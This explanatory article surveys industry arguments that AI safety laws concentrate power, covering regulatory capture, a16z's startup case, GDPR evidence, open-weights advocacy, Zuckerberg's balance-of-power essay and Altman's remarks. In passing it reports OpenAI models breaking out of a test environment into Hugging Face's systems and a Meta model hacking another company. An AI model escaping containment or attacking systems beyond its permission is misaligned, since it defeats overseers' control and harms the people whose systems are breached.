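# Anti-concentration arguments used by industry to oppose AI safety regulation

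## What the argument says and what it means by concentration

Anti-concentration arguments against AI safety regulation hold that laws written to make artificial intelligence safe will leave control of it with a few large companies and the government. Technology companies, investors and some legal scholars make these arguments, mostly against laws aimed at the most capable systems. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, wrote that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported the remark as part of a public quarrel over Anthropic's support for regulation, in which Amodei called this a false choice.

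A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Legislators need a more precise definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's statute covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, counting later modifications. Because that threshold stays fixed as models improve, a model can meet either definition without meeting the other.

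A model's weights are the numbers a developer gets by training it. A developer that releases the weights openly lets anyone download, run and modify the model. A closed developer keeps the weights private and sells access, so it can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some of them, or withdraw access altogether. Once the weights are public, no company can do any of this reliably. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* calls this difficulty the open-weight paradox, because the same release also spreads innovation and helps people defend their computers.

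A coverage threshold is the level of training compute (computing power, or the chips that supply it), training cost or revenue above which a law applies to a developer. For example, Illinois's new law places most of its duties on frontier developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains.

### The argument in four steps

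Its holders word it in many ways, but the general argument runs like this:

1. Safety rules cost money to follow, or they restrict what a developer may release.
2. Large closed companies can bear this. Startups and developers of open models cannot, or not nearly as easily.
3. Control of AI therefore narrows to the companies that can comply and the officials who supervise them.
4. Narrow control is worse than the risk the rules address.

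In Kahn's account, Sacks complains that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet, and that these rules then remove startups and open models as competitors. This complaint includes every part of the argument except the final comparison. Sacks adds a motive, which the argument does not need. A rule could reduce the number of competitors even if all its supporters were sincere, and a company could selfishly back a rule that did not harm its smaller rivals. Sacks also warned that a regulatory agency would create queues for approval and handicap the United States against China. That concern is about speed, and it would be equally strong or weak in an industry of a hundred equal firms.

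*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) is a useful source for the claim that narrow control is the greater danger, because Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, concedes so much to the other side. The essay accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the instinct to centralize access is understandable. Konwinski objects that "a handful of private companies" would then decide who can work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. But companies can bring that about by their own choices, without any law, so a person could share Konwinski's fear and still doubt that safety laws cause it.

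One can also accept that safety rules favor large companies and still want the rules. Kahn compares AI with restaurants: big chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small places do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison is limited because a city can lose a few dozen restaurants without anyone gaining power over the market, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, and losing two of them might matter a great deal. But it does show that the argument needs a further step from the claim that rules favor large companies to the conclusion that they should be rejected, and compliance costs alone don't justify that step.

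### Four things called concentration

The word covers at least four different conditions in this debate, and people slide between them, often within a paragraph.

One meaning of concentration is market concentration, in which a few sellers hold most of the sales or capacity. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each seller's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the use of frontier models near 1,150, equivalent to about nine equal sellers, and cloud computing at 1,410, or about seven. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Scores are much higher further up the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need,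 scores 4,174, advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them.

These figures count against the claim that a few model developers have already cornered the market, but they are not conclusive. Akimitsu cites the standard warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. Shares of current use are also poor evidence about who could build next year's best model.

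That points to a second condition, in which few organizations have the best models. A market can have a dozen sellers with two or three well ahead of the rest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, says that only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models, and names Microsoft with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This kind of concentration can change quickly. Axios reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached frontier-level performance in the summer of 2026 and that anyone could download its weights.

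Ownership of compute changes more slowly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among these five, and Epoch AI also finds that the top frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute. So the companies with the best models only partly overlap with those that own the most chips.

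Last, concentration can mean that few people hold political power, whether they sit in a government or run a firm. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, describes the problem as worst where people cannot understand a decision that affects them, negotiate its terms, change providers or get a review. The existence of a rival product does not solve these problems, so counting sellers is little help here. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds the state, which can use AI for surveillance and automated administration. Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes nearly all important decisions without effective checks.

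A measure can reduce one kind of concentration and increase another. Suppose the company with the best model publishes its weights. Thousands of people now hold the model, so the second kind of concentration falls. But running a large model at scale takes many chips, so the advantage passes to whoever owns them. Amodei made this point in the August exchange, saying that open weights "simply shift the concentration somewhat" toward those with the most compute. Nobody's share of the chips has changed, but a given share now brings more power. Amodei sells a closed model and so has an interest in making this argument. The mechanism is real enough, but how large the shift is remains an open question.

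This matters for the four-step argument because the argument starts with compliance costs, which affect the number of sellers, and ends with a warning mostly about political power, that control of AI is too dangerous to leave to a few. It needs a further claim to connect the two. Akimitsu mentions one candidate, the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm with market power can afford political influence and has good reason to want it, so each kind of power increases the other. That is plausible, but it needs its own evidence, particularly if the market still has the equivalent of nine equal sellers.

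### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or part of it, shapes regulation for its own benefit. Discussions of it nearly always go back to a 1971 paper by the Chicago economist George Stigler, *The theory of economic regulation*. (Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the paper does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture".) Stigler argued, in the paper's most famous line, that an industry has usually "acquired" the regulation that governs it, and that the rules mainly serve its interests.

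The reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which no citizen shares. An industry can use that power to get a subsidy, keep out new rivals, hamper substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fix prices. A cash subsidy is often not the best option, because new firms enter the industry and take a share of it. Stigler therefore offers the general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will seek to control entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with this because they cannot vote on each issue separately. They elect representatives with wide discretion, and a loss spread thinly over the whole public rarely decides an election.

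Stigler's example is the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks. The limits, which appeared to protect the highways, followed the railroads' interests quite closely, though the condition of the highways also mattered.

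Dickinson (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *Law Proofing the Future*. Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular new technology end up serving companies like Google and Facebook, and that society would do better to rely on the general law of fraud, injury and contract.

In a largely admiring retrospective, ProMarket lists the weaknesses of Stigler's paper, the first being that its most famous line claims too much. Stigler's own evidence also shows that capture by an industry need not mean capture by its largest firms, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The AI version of the argument tends to leave this out. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. A coverage threshold that exempts small AI developers seems to favor small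 firms in a similar way.

Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, offers a milder version that is probably more useful to opponents of AI rules. The Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes his view that a rule can do good on balance and still favor large firms. Established companies can more easily afford the high cost of proving a new drug safe and effective than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of the market. Rules can have these effects even if the industry did nothing to obtain them.

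### Bootleggers and Baptists

The debate's other stock image comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle observed that two groups support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them out of conviction, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. The campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and Yandle added in a later article that the profiteers help pay for the politics.

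*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* argues that the profiteers care about the details of a rule. Bootleggers want a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not on drinking it. The 1977 Clean Air Act required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal, which pleased both environmentalists and producers of dirty coal in the eastern states. Yandle's warning signs include stricter standards for newcomers than for existing firms, and rules that prescribe a technology instead of a result.

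Opponents of AI safety laws cast people who fear a catastrophe as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger. The comparison gives a reason to read the text of a law and see whom its details favor, but it can't show that the law is bad, since a Sunday closing law might well reduce drinking whoever profits from it. The comparison also applies to removing regulation. As Yandle says, regulation is relief for some and a burden for others. The same is true of its removal, so sincere believers in open technology may find themselves allied with companies that simply want fewer obligations.

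### The laws and the four camps

Few laws are at issue. California enacted one in September 2025 and New York another in December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Illinois followed in July 2026 and was the first state to require an annual independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal proposals as of December 4, 2026. Congress has enacted none of them. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and would therefore shift some power from companies to officials.

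Four camps argue over such laws. Investors such as Sacks oppose new rules because they expect the rules to put control of AI in fewer hands, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia also fear a small group of gatekeepers, Axios reports. Anthropic and other AI companies that support safety rules reply that legislators can write them to bind the largest developers and leave room for smaller ones. Anti-monopoly advocates want more regulation but don't want the AI companies to write it. Noah (2026) takes a similar position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calling Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed and warning against leaving the answer to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some safety researchers support safety rules but also fear that AI will let a few people in a company or government escape the checks on their power, and opponents of the rules can quote them on this.

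## The case that safety rules protect large companies from competition

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has money at stake because it invests in AI startups, has argued since 2023 that AI safety rules protect large companies from competition. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), contrast Big Tech with "Little Tech", their name for startups. They say that a successful company begins as a startup, becomes dominant, and then seeks laws that later startups cannot meet. They write that this has produced government-backed monopolies and cartels in market after market. They promise to support politicians who favor startups and to oppose those who don't, whatever their party.

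In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) had already applied this reasoning to AI. In his version of Yandle's story, the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government approved a few AI vendors and kept out startups and open models. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act. He says the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 are now much larger. This is weak evidence, because they might have grown just as much without the law, and Andreessen offers no comparison. Peltzman's point that compliance costs drove out smaller banks does at least suggest how the law could have helped large ones.

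The firm doesn't object to large companies as such. Andreessen calls the big AI companies "jewels of modern capitalism" and wants them to build as fast as they can, provided the government does not shield them from rivals. He wants the government to neither obstruct nor help startups, and to put no regulatory barriers in the way of open models. *The Little Tech Agenda* criticizes regulators for stopping large companies from buying startups. That position makes sense for an investor, who often profits from such sales, and the prospect of a sale also draws money into new companies. But each sale removes a possible competitor. a16z argues against one cause of concentration, government rules, and says less about the others.

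### How a rule could favor large companies

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety plan or an outside audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion. If a law costs every developer $2 million a year, a startup with $10 million in revenue pays 20% of its revenue, and a company with $10 billion pays 0.02%. Midha (2024) calls this kind of effect a "regressive tax" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*. Midha was then a partner at a16z, and SB 1047 was a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. As Midha describes it, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to certify, before training, that a model would not provide hazardous capabilities, and would have made them liable for what other people did with their models.

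Large companies may also find it easier to absorb the cost of compliance. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, point out that the leading developers all offer free versions of their models, so they often have no price to raise. A company with other sources of income can use them to pay for compliance without raising prices, but a startup that sells only AI has to either lose money or raise its prices and lose customers.

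For startups, the staff time that compliance takes may matter more than the money. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, describes a typical company as seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. If a law requires an impact report, the company must hire someone or use an outside firm, which slows development. Some startups have no lawyer at all, according to *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025).

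Legal uncertainty adds another burden. Midha says that SB 1047 defined hazardous capabilities so vaguely that developers would have to prove a negative, and that no rational founder would risk prison or financial ruin to do so. Investors can reason the same way. Google could easily pay a $50 million judgment that would bankrupt most startups, so vague liability makes a startup a worse investment even if nobody ever sues it.

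Someone has to settle what a safety rule's vague terms mean. Legislators amended SB 1047 to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but Midha says it is unclear whether that figure includes researchers' salaries, data purchases or earlier training runs, and whether a company that modifies someone else's model must count what the original developer spent. Large companies can send lawyers and lobbyists to argue over these questions. Andreessen and Horowitz say that startups, as an industry, aren't represented in Washington the way big companies are.

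The firm also expects rules to expand. Andreessen argues that once a framework exists for restricting the worst content, agencies and activists demand that it cover more, and he calls this slippery slope "an inevitability." He bases this on the history of social media, where his worry is censorship. The argument applies to competition only if each expansion adds costs that small companies bear less easily, which is plausible but a separate claim. The version of SB 1047 that Midha discussed in June 2024 would at least have created the kind of agency Andreessen has in mind, with the power to set safety standards and funding from developers' fees and fines. Legislators removed the agency before passing the bill.

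Finally, delay hurts newcomers more than established companies. a16z's Appenzeller compares competition among startups to a foot race. If every developer must wait six months for permission to release a model, an established company keeps selling its existing products, while a startup spends its investors' money and earns nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy think the possibility of being kept from releasing a model threatens startups more than compliance costs do. This argument applies only to laws that require permission or let someone block a release. SB 1047 had developers certify their own models, and a law that only requires disclosure doesn't make developers wait for approval.

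### Regulate use, not development

a16z's alternative is to punish people who use AI to do harm and to leave the building of models alone. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, gives the fullest statement of it. Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, notes that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer and has no special regime for how to make hammers. Legislators likewise left the basic protocols of the internet alone and held people responsible for what they did with them.

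If a company trains a model and publishes its weights, and a swindler adapts the model to cheat retirees out of their savings, prosecutors under a16z's approach would charge the swindler with fraud, just as if he had used a telephone. The company would have had no duty to test the model for this use, and the victims could not sue it under the "zero liability at the model layer" that Midha wants. Similarly, an employer that used an AI tool that discriminated against applicants would be liable under civil rights law.

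The approach depends on existing law covering most harms. Andreessen goes further and says that every proposed bad use of AI he knows of is already illegal, including hacking, bank theft, terrorism and making a bioweapon. His firm, a16z, has since become more cautious. Its proposal, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, calls for the Justice Department and other enforcement agencies to look for gaps in existing law, and for Congress to fill them where necessary and give the agencies more money and expertise. It also proposes new protections for children.

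The roadmap even accepts some rules for models themselves. Developers of base models would disclose each model's builder, release date, training data period, intended use, languages and license. A federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control. States would police harmful uses within their borders, and Congress would take the lead in regulating model development. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Perault said the firm does not want zero regulation. Its funds last ten years, and a boom that ended in scandal would ruin their returns.

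Punishing people who misuse AI works well for fraud, because swindlers are numerous, each does limited damage, and the prospect of prison deters some of them. It works much less well for an attack with a biological weapon, because punishment cannot undo the deaths and the attacker may not care about prison. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast and shares much of a16z's outlook, says that prevention is the only real answer to irreversible harms. He also worries about what companies do with powerful models in secret before any release, which a law about customers' misuse would not cover.

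The analogies are selective too. Governments don't tell anyone how to make a hammer, but they do set safety standards for cars, and Midha's own comparison is with carmakers. Midha reasonably objects to blaming a carmaker for every accident in a car that the driver has modified, but that doesn't justify freeing the carmaker from any duty to test the brakes.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

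The best evidence for the competition argument comes from outside AI. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the law affected the companies that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. These vendors usually receive data about a site's visitors, so under the GDPR each one became a legal risk to the site using it.

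The researchers chose more than 27,000 of the most popular websites in the EU, the United States, Canada and the world. They opened each homepage with an automated browser that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors it contacted. They did this just before enforcement began and another 13 times before the end of 2018.

Within a week, the average site had cut its vendors from 14.5 to 12.4, or by about 15%, and sites mostly kept the large ones. Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, rose by 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25% for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%, so the overall increase came from those two companies. Their market share grew even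 though they also lost customers. The share of sites using Facebook, for example, fell from 49.8% to 45.0%.

The effect did not last in most of the market. By the end of 2018 the number of vendors and the overall concentration index were back where they had started, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Competition may recover from a shock of this kind, or websites may have learned that they could ignore the law, since European regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020.

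Johnson and colleagues are cautious about attributing these changes to the law. They had no control group, because sites outside Europe also had to comply if they sought European visitors, and they observed the market only once before enforcement. They trust the one-week figures most, since three quarters of the drop came within about two days of the deadline and little else could explain it. The later figures mix the law's effects with the industry's ordinary growth. The concentration index also started very low, so a 17% rise left the market as a whole far from monopoly. Some parts of it, such as visitor statistics, were already highly concentrated and became more so.

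Johnson and colleagues also cite studies in which venture capital investment in European technology companies fell when the GDPR took effect, and others in which limits on advertising made the cigarette and alcohol markets more concentrated. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study that estimated that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones after the GDPR.

The study applies only partly to AI. It shows that a rule can favor large companies even if they did not write it, but it didn't measure fixed compliance costs, which come first in a16z's argument. Concentration rose because customers, facing legal risk of their own, stayed with the vendors they thought best or safest. A law that makes businesses responsible for the AI tools they choose could well have the same effect. Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination is one example, since it puts duties on businesses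 that deploy AI as well as on developers. Frontier safety laws mostly put duties on the developer, so customers have less reason to avoid small suppliers. Legislators also try to exempt small developers from frontier laws, whereas the GDPR applied to companies of all sizes.

### Facts and predictions

Anyone could now check some of a16z's premises, such as the claims that compliance costs are mostly fixed and that developers of open models hold back releases for fear of lawsuits. The firm supports these claims mainly with what it hears from the companies it invests in. Such testimony is well informed, but it comes from an interested party and rarely includes figures. Midha, for example, gives no estimate of what SB 1047 would have cost a startup.

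Other premises are predictions. The firm expects thresholds to apply to small companies and regulators to extend their reach. Midha predicted that SB 1047 would make most startups leave for friendlier states or countries and would crush open AI research in the United States. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can test either forecast.

The whole case also depends on a prediction that the danger is low, since a rule that prevents a catastrophe may be worth some loss of competition. Andreessen says it is a category error to think AI could decide to kill people, because AI is not alive. Appenzeller argued in 2025 that models were far from acting on their own because they could work for a few hours at most and only on very simple tasks, but models have since gone well past that.

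### Exemptions for small companies

One response to this argument is to exempt small companies. Perault says legislators often tell him that their bills were never meant to cover startups and ask him how to leave them out. The firm argues that the usual exemptions fail.

Thresholds based on computing power become outdated. a16z's Appenzeller calls any fixed number "a time bomb", because a leading AI chip now performs about four quadrillion operations per second, roughly a thousand times as many as ten years earlier. At that speed, a single chip would need almost 800 years to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. After another thousandfold improvement it would need less than ten months, and a hobbyist could reach the threshold at home. Midha adds that better algorithms will let developers match today's models with far less computation. That is true, but it would also let a developer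 build a powerful model and stay below the threshold. This gives reason to doubt that the law will cover the right models, but it doesn't support the claim that the law will burden small companies.

A threshold in dollars doesn't have the same problem, because a hobbyist will not spend $100 million however fast chips become. Appenzeller replies that some startups spend that much on training in their first year, and that the total is hard to calculate for a company that builds on an open model, since it may not know how much the original model cost to train. The firm prefers a test based on revenue, because a company with $500 million in sales can usually afford lawyers, though it mentions one that reached that level after about 15 months with only tens of employees. That company is a poor example of hardship, and Perault concedes that legislators could fairly expect such a company to hire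 a general counsel. The firm also needs a threshold of its own, since its roadmap would exempt "less powerful models" from disclosure, which requires deciding which models qualify.

The firm has a better point about startups that build on models other companies release openly, as many do. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that New York's bill, as it stood in September 2025, could make the original developer liable for a service that someone else built and offered in the state. A developer that has published its weights cannot prevent others from doing this. If it keeps its next model closed as a result, every startup that would have used that model loses it, including those that no law covers. Exempting startups from the law does not solve this problem. Appenzeller says that the licenses of some open models already exclude the European Union. The size of the problem depends on how many developers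 withhold models because of the law, since a company may also keep a model closed because it earns more that way.

a16z wants startups to compete at the frontier, so even a threshold that legislators updated every year would not satisfy it. A startup would lose an exemption based on its model's power, and take on the safety duties, just as the model became good enough to threaten the leaders.

How much this matters depends on how many startups could get that far. Labenz traces much of his disagreement with a16z to factual questions like this one. He points in particular to whether scaling laws (the observed patterns by which models improve with more computing power) mean that only a few giant companies will advance the frontier over the next few years. If so, safety rules will exclude almost no one who could otherwise have paid for the chips. Appenzeller is more hopeful and says a couple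 of doctoral students can sometimes raise more than $100 million. But a startup with that much money can also afford a lawyer, so its more serious worries would be delay and liability.

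## The case that wide access to AI is a check on power

The second industry argument is mainly about political power. The argument is that if many people and organizations have powerful AI, none of them can dominate the rest, so restricting access for safety's sake may create a worse danger than it removes. Unlike Andreessen's case against safety rules, this argument doesn't depend on AI being fairly harmless, and some of its supporters think it gets stronger as AI gets more dangerous.

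### Howard's gap in power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) gave the fullest early statement of this argument. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable "frontier" models and a regulator to enforce them, perhaps by licensing developers. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google.

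These models are general-purpose, and Howard thinks nobody can make a general-purpose model that can't be used for harm, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used for blackmail. A developer that must guarantee safety can therefore only keep the model private and sell a narrow service based on it, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Open-weight models could never meet that standard, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it for a new purpose.

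People inside the company still have full access to the model. They can fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task) and study and alter its weights, while everyone else can only type questions to it. Insiders can also use each model to build a better successor, so the gap between them and outsiders keeps growing.

Howard then argues that licensing would keep full models mainly from the law-abiding public. If AI is the most powerful technology in history, everyone who cares about money or power will want the full version. A rich company or a government can train its own, which he thought would cost about $100 million. Criminals can bribe or blackmail an employee, or steal the weights, which cost nothing to copy. Ambitious people can take jobs at the AI companies or on the licensing board, which might become the most powerful body in the world. Howard expects the resulting gap in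 power to lead to violence or subservience, as he thinks large gaps usually have.

Howard says the danger of licensing depends on how far AI goes. If progress levels off, licensing would be unnecessary and might let a few companies capture a valuable market, which he says we could live with. If AI becomes enormously powerful, licensing could be disastrous. High stakes are his reason for worrying about concentration, so arguing that the stakes are too high to worry about it doesn't answer him.

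Parts of the essay are now out of date. Any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could have afforded Howard's $100 million figure, but Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. The higher cost widens the gap Howard fears, but it would also produce much of that gap without any licensing law. Howard also thought there was time to wait, citing a forecast of less than a 1% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2043.

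Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If testing counts as use, then rules about use must cover what developers do before release, which is close to what Howard opposed.

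There is also some tension in his account of theft, which requires model weights to leak often enough for criminals to get them but not so often that the public does too. That could well happen, since most people don't look for stolen software on hidden websites. Better security at AI companies would reduce the danger from criminals, but not from the companies themselves or from governments.

Howard would regulate high-risk applications. He would also require anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure to disclose it and sometimes to pass an audit first. He argues against licensing and limits on release. His argument has little force against a law that requires developers to publish their safety plans, because such a law doesn't restrict access to AI.

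### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the argument gained much richer supporters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, and the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted a three-page letter with 25 signatories, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison says that Microsoft organized it, and in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) he reads it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights.

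Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories say that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They expect the resulting competition, among chip and cloud companies as well as model developers, to keep the gains from ending up in "a few hands." They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They ask the government to widen access to compute, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

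Three days later, Nvidia made the point about power more directly in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, warning that blanket restrictions on open frontier systems could concentrate power and dependence in a few closed providers.

None of the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). They included makers of chips and servers, cloud and security companies, investors such as a16z, and developers of open models. Nvidia earns more when an additional model creates demand for its chips. Open models suit it particularly well because organizations that run them on their own machines have to buy chips, since unlike Google and Amazon they don't design their own. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*,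 points out that Replit has an interest in cheaper models because it builds services on other companies' models.

OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Amazon joined later, and by August 3 the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories. Commercial interest doesn't easily explain OpenAI's signature, since cheap open models could cut into its profits. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. In June the administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Signing was also easy, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to release anything.

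### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a short version of his argument in the *Wall Street Journal* on July 28. He wrote that the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta's much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on August 10. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that it appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

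Zuckerberg doubts that anyone can make a single superintelligence benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. He would instead rely on a balance of power in which each person has a superintelligent agent that pursues that person's goals, so that people can check each other, companies and governments. Several frontier labs whose models have different values would add another check. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a lab to train powerful models and keep them for itself.

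He illustrates this with a lawyer. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he could win cases he deserved to lose, but trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. The example suits his theory because a trial already has two sides, fixed rules and a judge. A biological attack has none of these, and even if the victims have an equally skilled biologist, the help may come too late. The two sides might not be equal even in court, since Meta plans to auction extra computing power to users.

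Zuckerberg says that defenders must always have more power than criminal attackers, not equal power. He expects defenders to have more compute and sometimes more advanced models. Labs would give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could repair critical systems before the models are released. This may be sensible, but it would give the state better AI than its citizens have, and the same essay warns of government tyranny. His main safeguard is a private mode in which not even Meta could see what a person's agent knows.

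Zuckerberg also raises the harder problem of an AI system that improves itself. Such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and so outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. He proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough compute to keep up with such a system while still devoting most of that compute to people's own goals. At this point his plan depends mainly on a few very large companies keeping a promise, rather than on wide access.

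The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that agents running on Meta's infrastructure, under Meta's licenses, would distribute access but not power. He calls this "home ownership in a company town" (quoted in Shimabukuro 2026). Releasing open weights would partly answer his objection, and Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer alongside Zuckerberg's essay. It promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But Zuckerberg commits Meta only to releasing "some" open models, and his statement that it will "resume" doing so implies that it had stopped.

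### Konwinski and Altman on control by a few

Konwinski illustrates the power that worries him with a policy Anthropic adopted in 2026, which could silently worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski thinks the real problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He fears a "permissioned frontier," where scientists can do the most advanced work only if they join one of a few secretive labs.

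He blames this on the enormous cost of frontier research and the incentives of a few organizations, not on safety laws, and he explicitly rejects openness regardless of the consequences. His remedy is a research commons, a shared institution where governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for academic and industry scientists to use frontier-scale compute. He admits that it could not match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead its scientists to ideas those labs overlook. Databricks, which he co-founded, is among the letter's later signatories.

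Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related argument in an August 23 interview with the podcaster David Senra. He said he feared that a handful of companies or people would control AI and leave everyone else without a say. He thinks fear of AI could bring this about. He said people terrified of losing control of AI feel a need to protect the world and come to think "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) takes this as a veiled reference to Amodei.

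OpenAI keeps its best models closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025, so the wide access Altman has in mind seems to consist largely of having many customers. He is also open to some safety rules. Axios reported that in July he talked with the White House about tools for slowing AI development, which he wants the government to control. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September he named loss of control and concentrated power as the two biggest risks and welcomed a federal safety framework.

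### Four reasons for wide access

Between them, the supporters of wide access give at least four reasons for it, and the reasons don't all support the same policy.

One argument for wide access is that AI helps defenders as well as attackers. If a burglar can use AI to find a weak lock, the owner can use it to find and fix the lock first. Defenders need a capable model to do this, but they could rent a closed one if its developer let them.

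Another argument for open weights is that they help customers avoid lock-in. An organization that holds a model's weights can keep using the model after the developer raises prices, changes the rules or closes down. It can also keep using the model if the government orders the developer to stop selling it, so open weights offer some protection against the state as well as companies. The protection is modest, though, because an old model becomes less useful as better ones appear.

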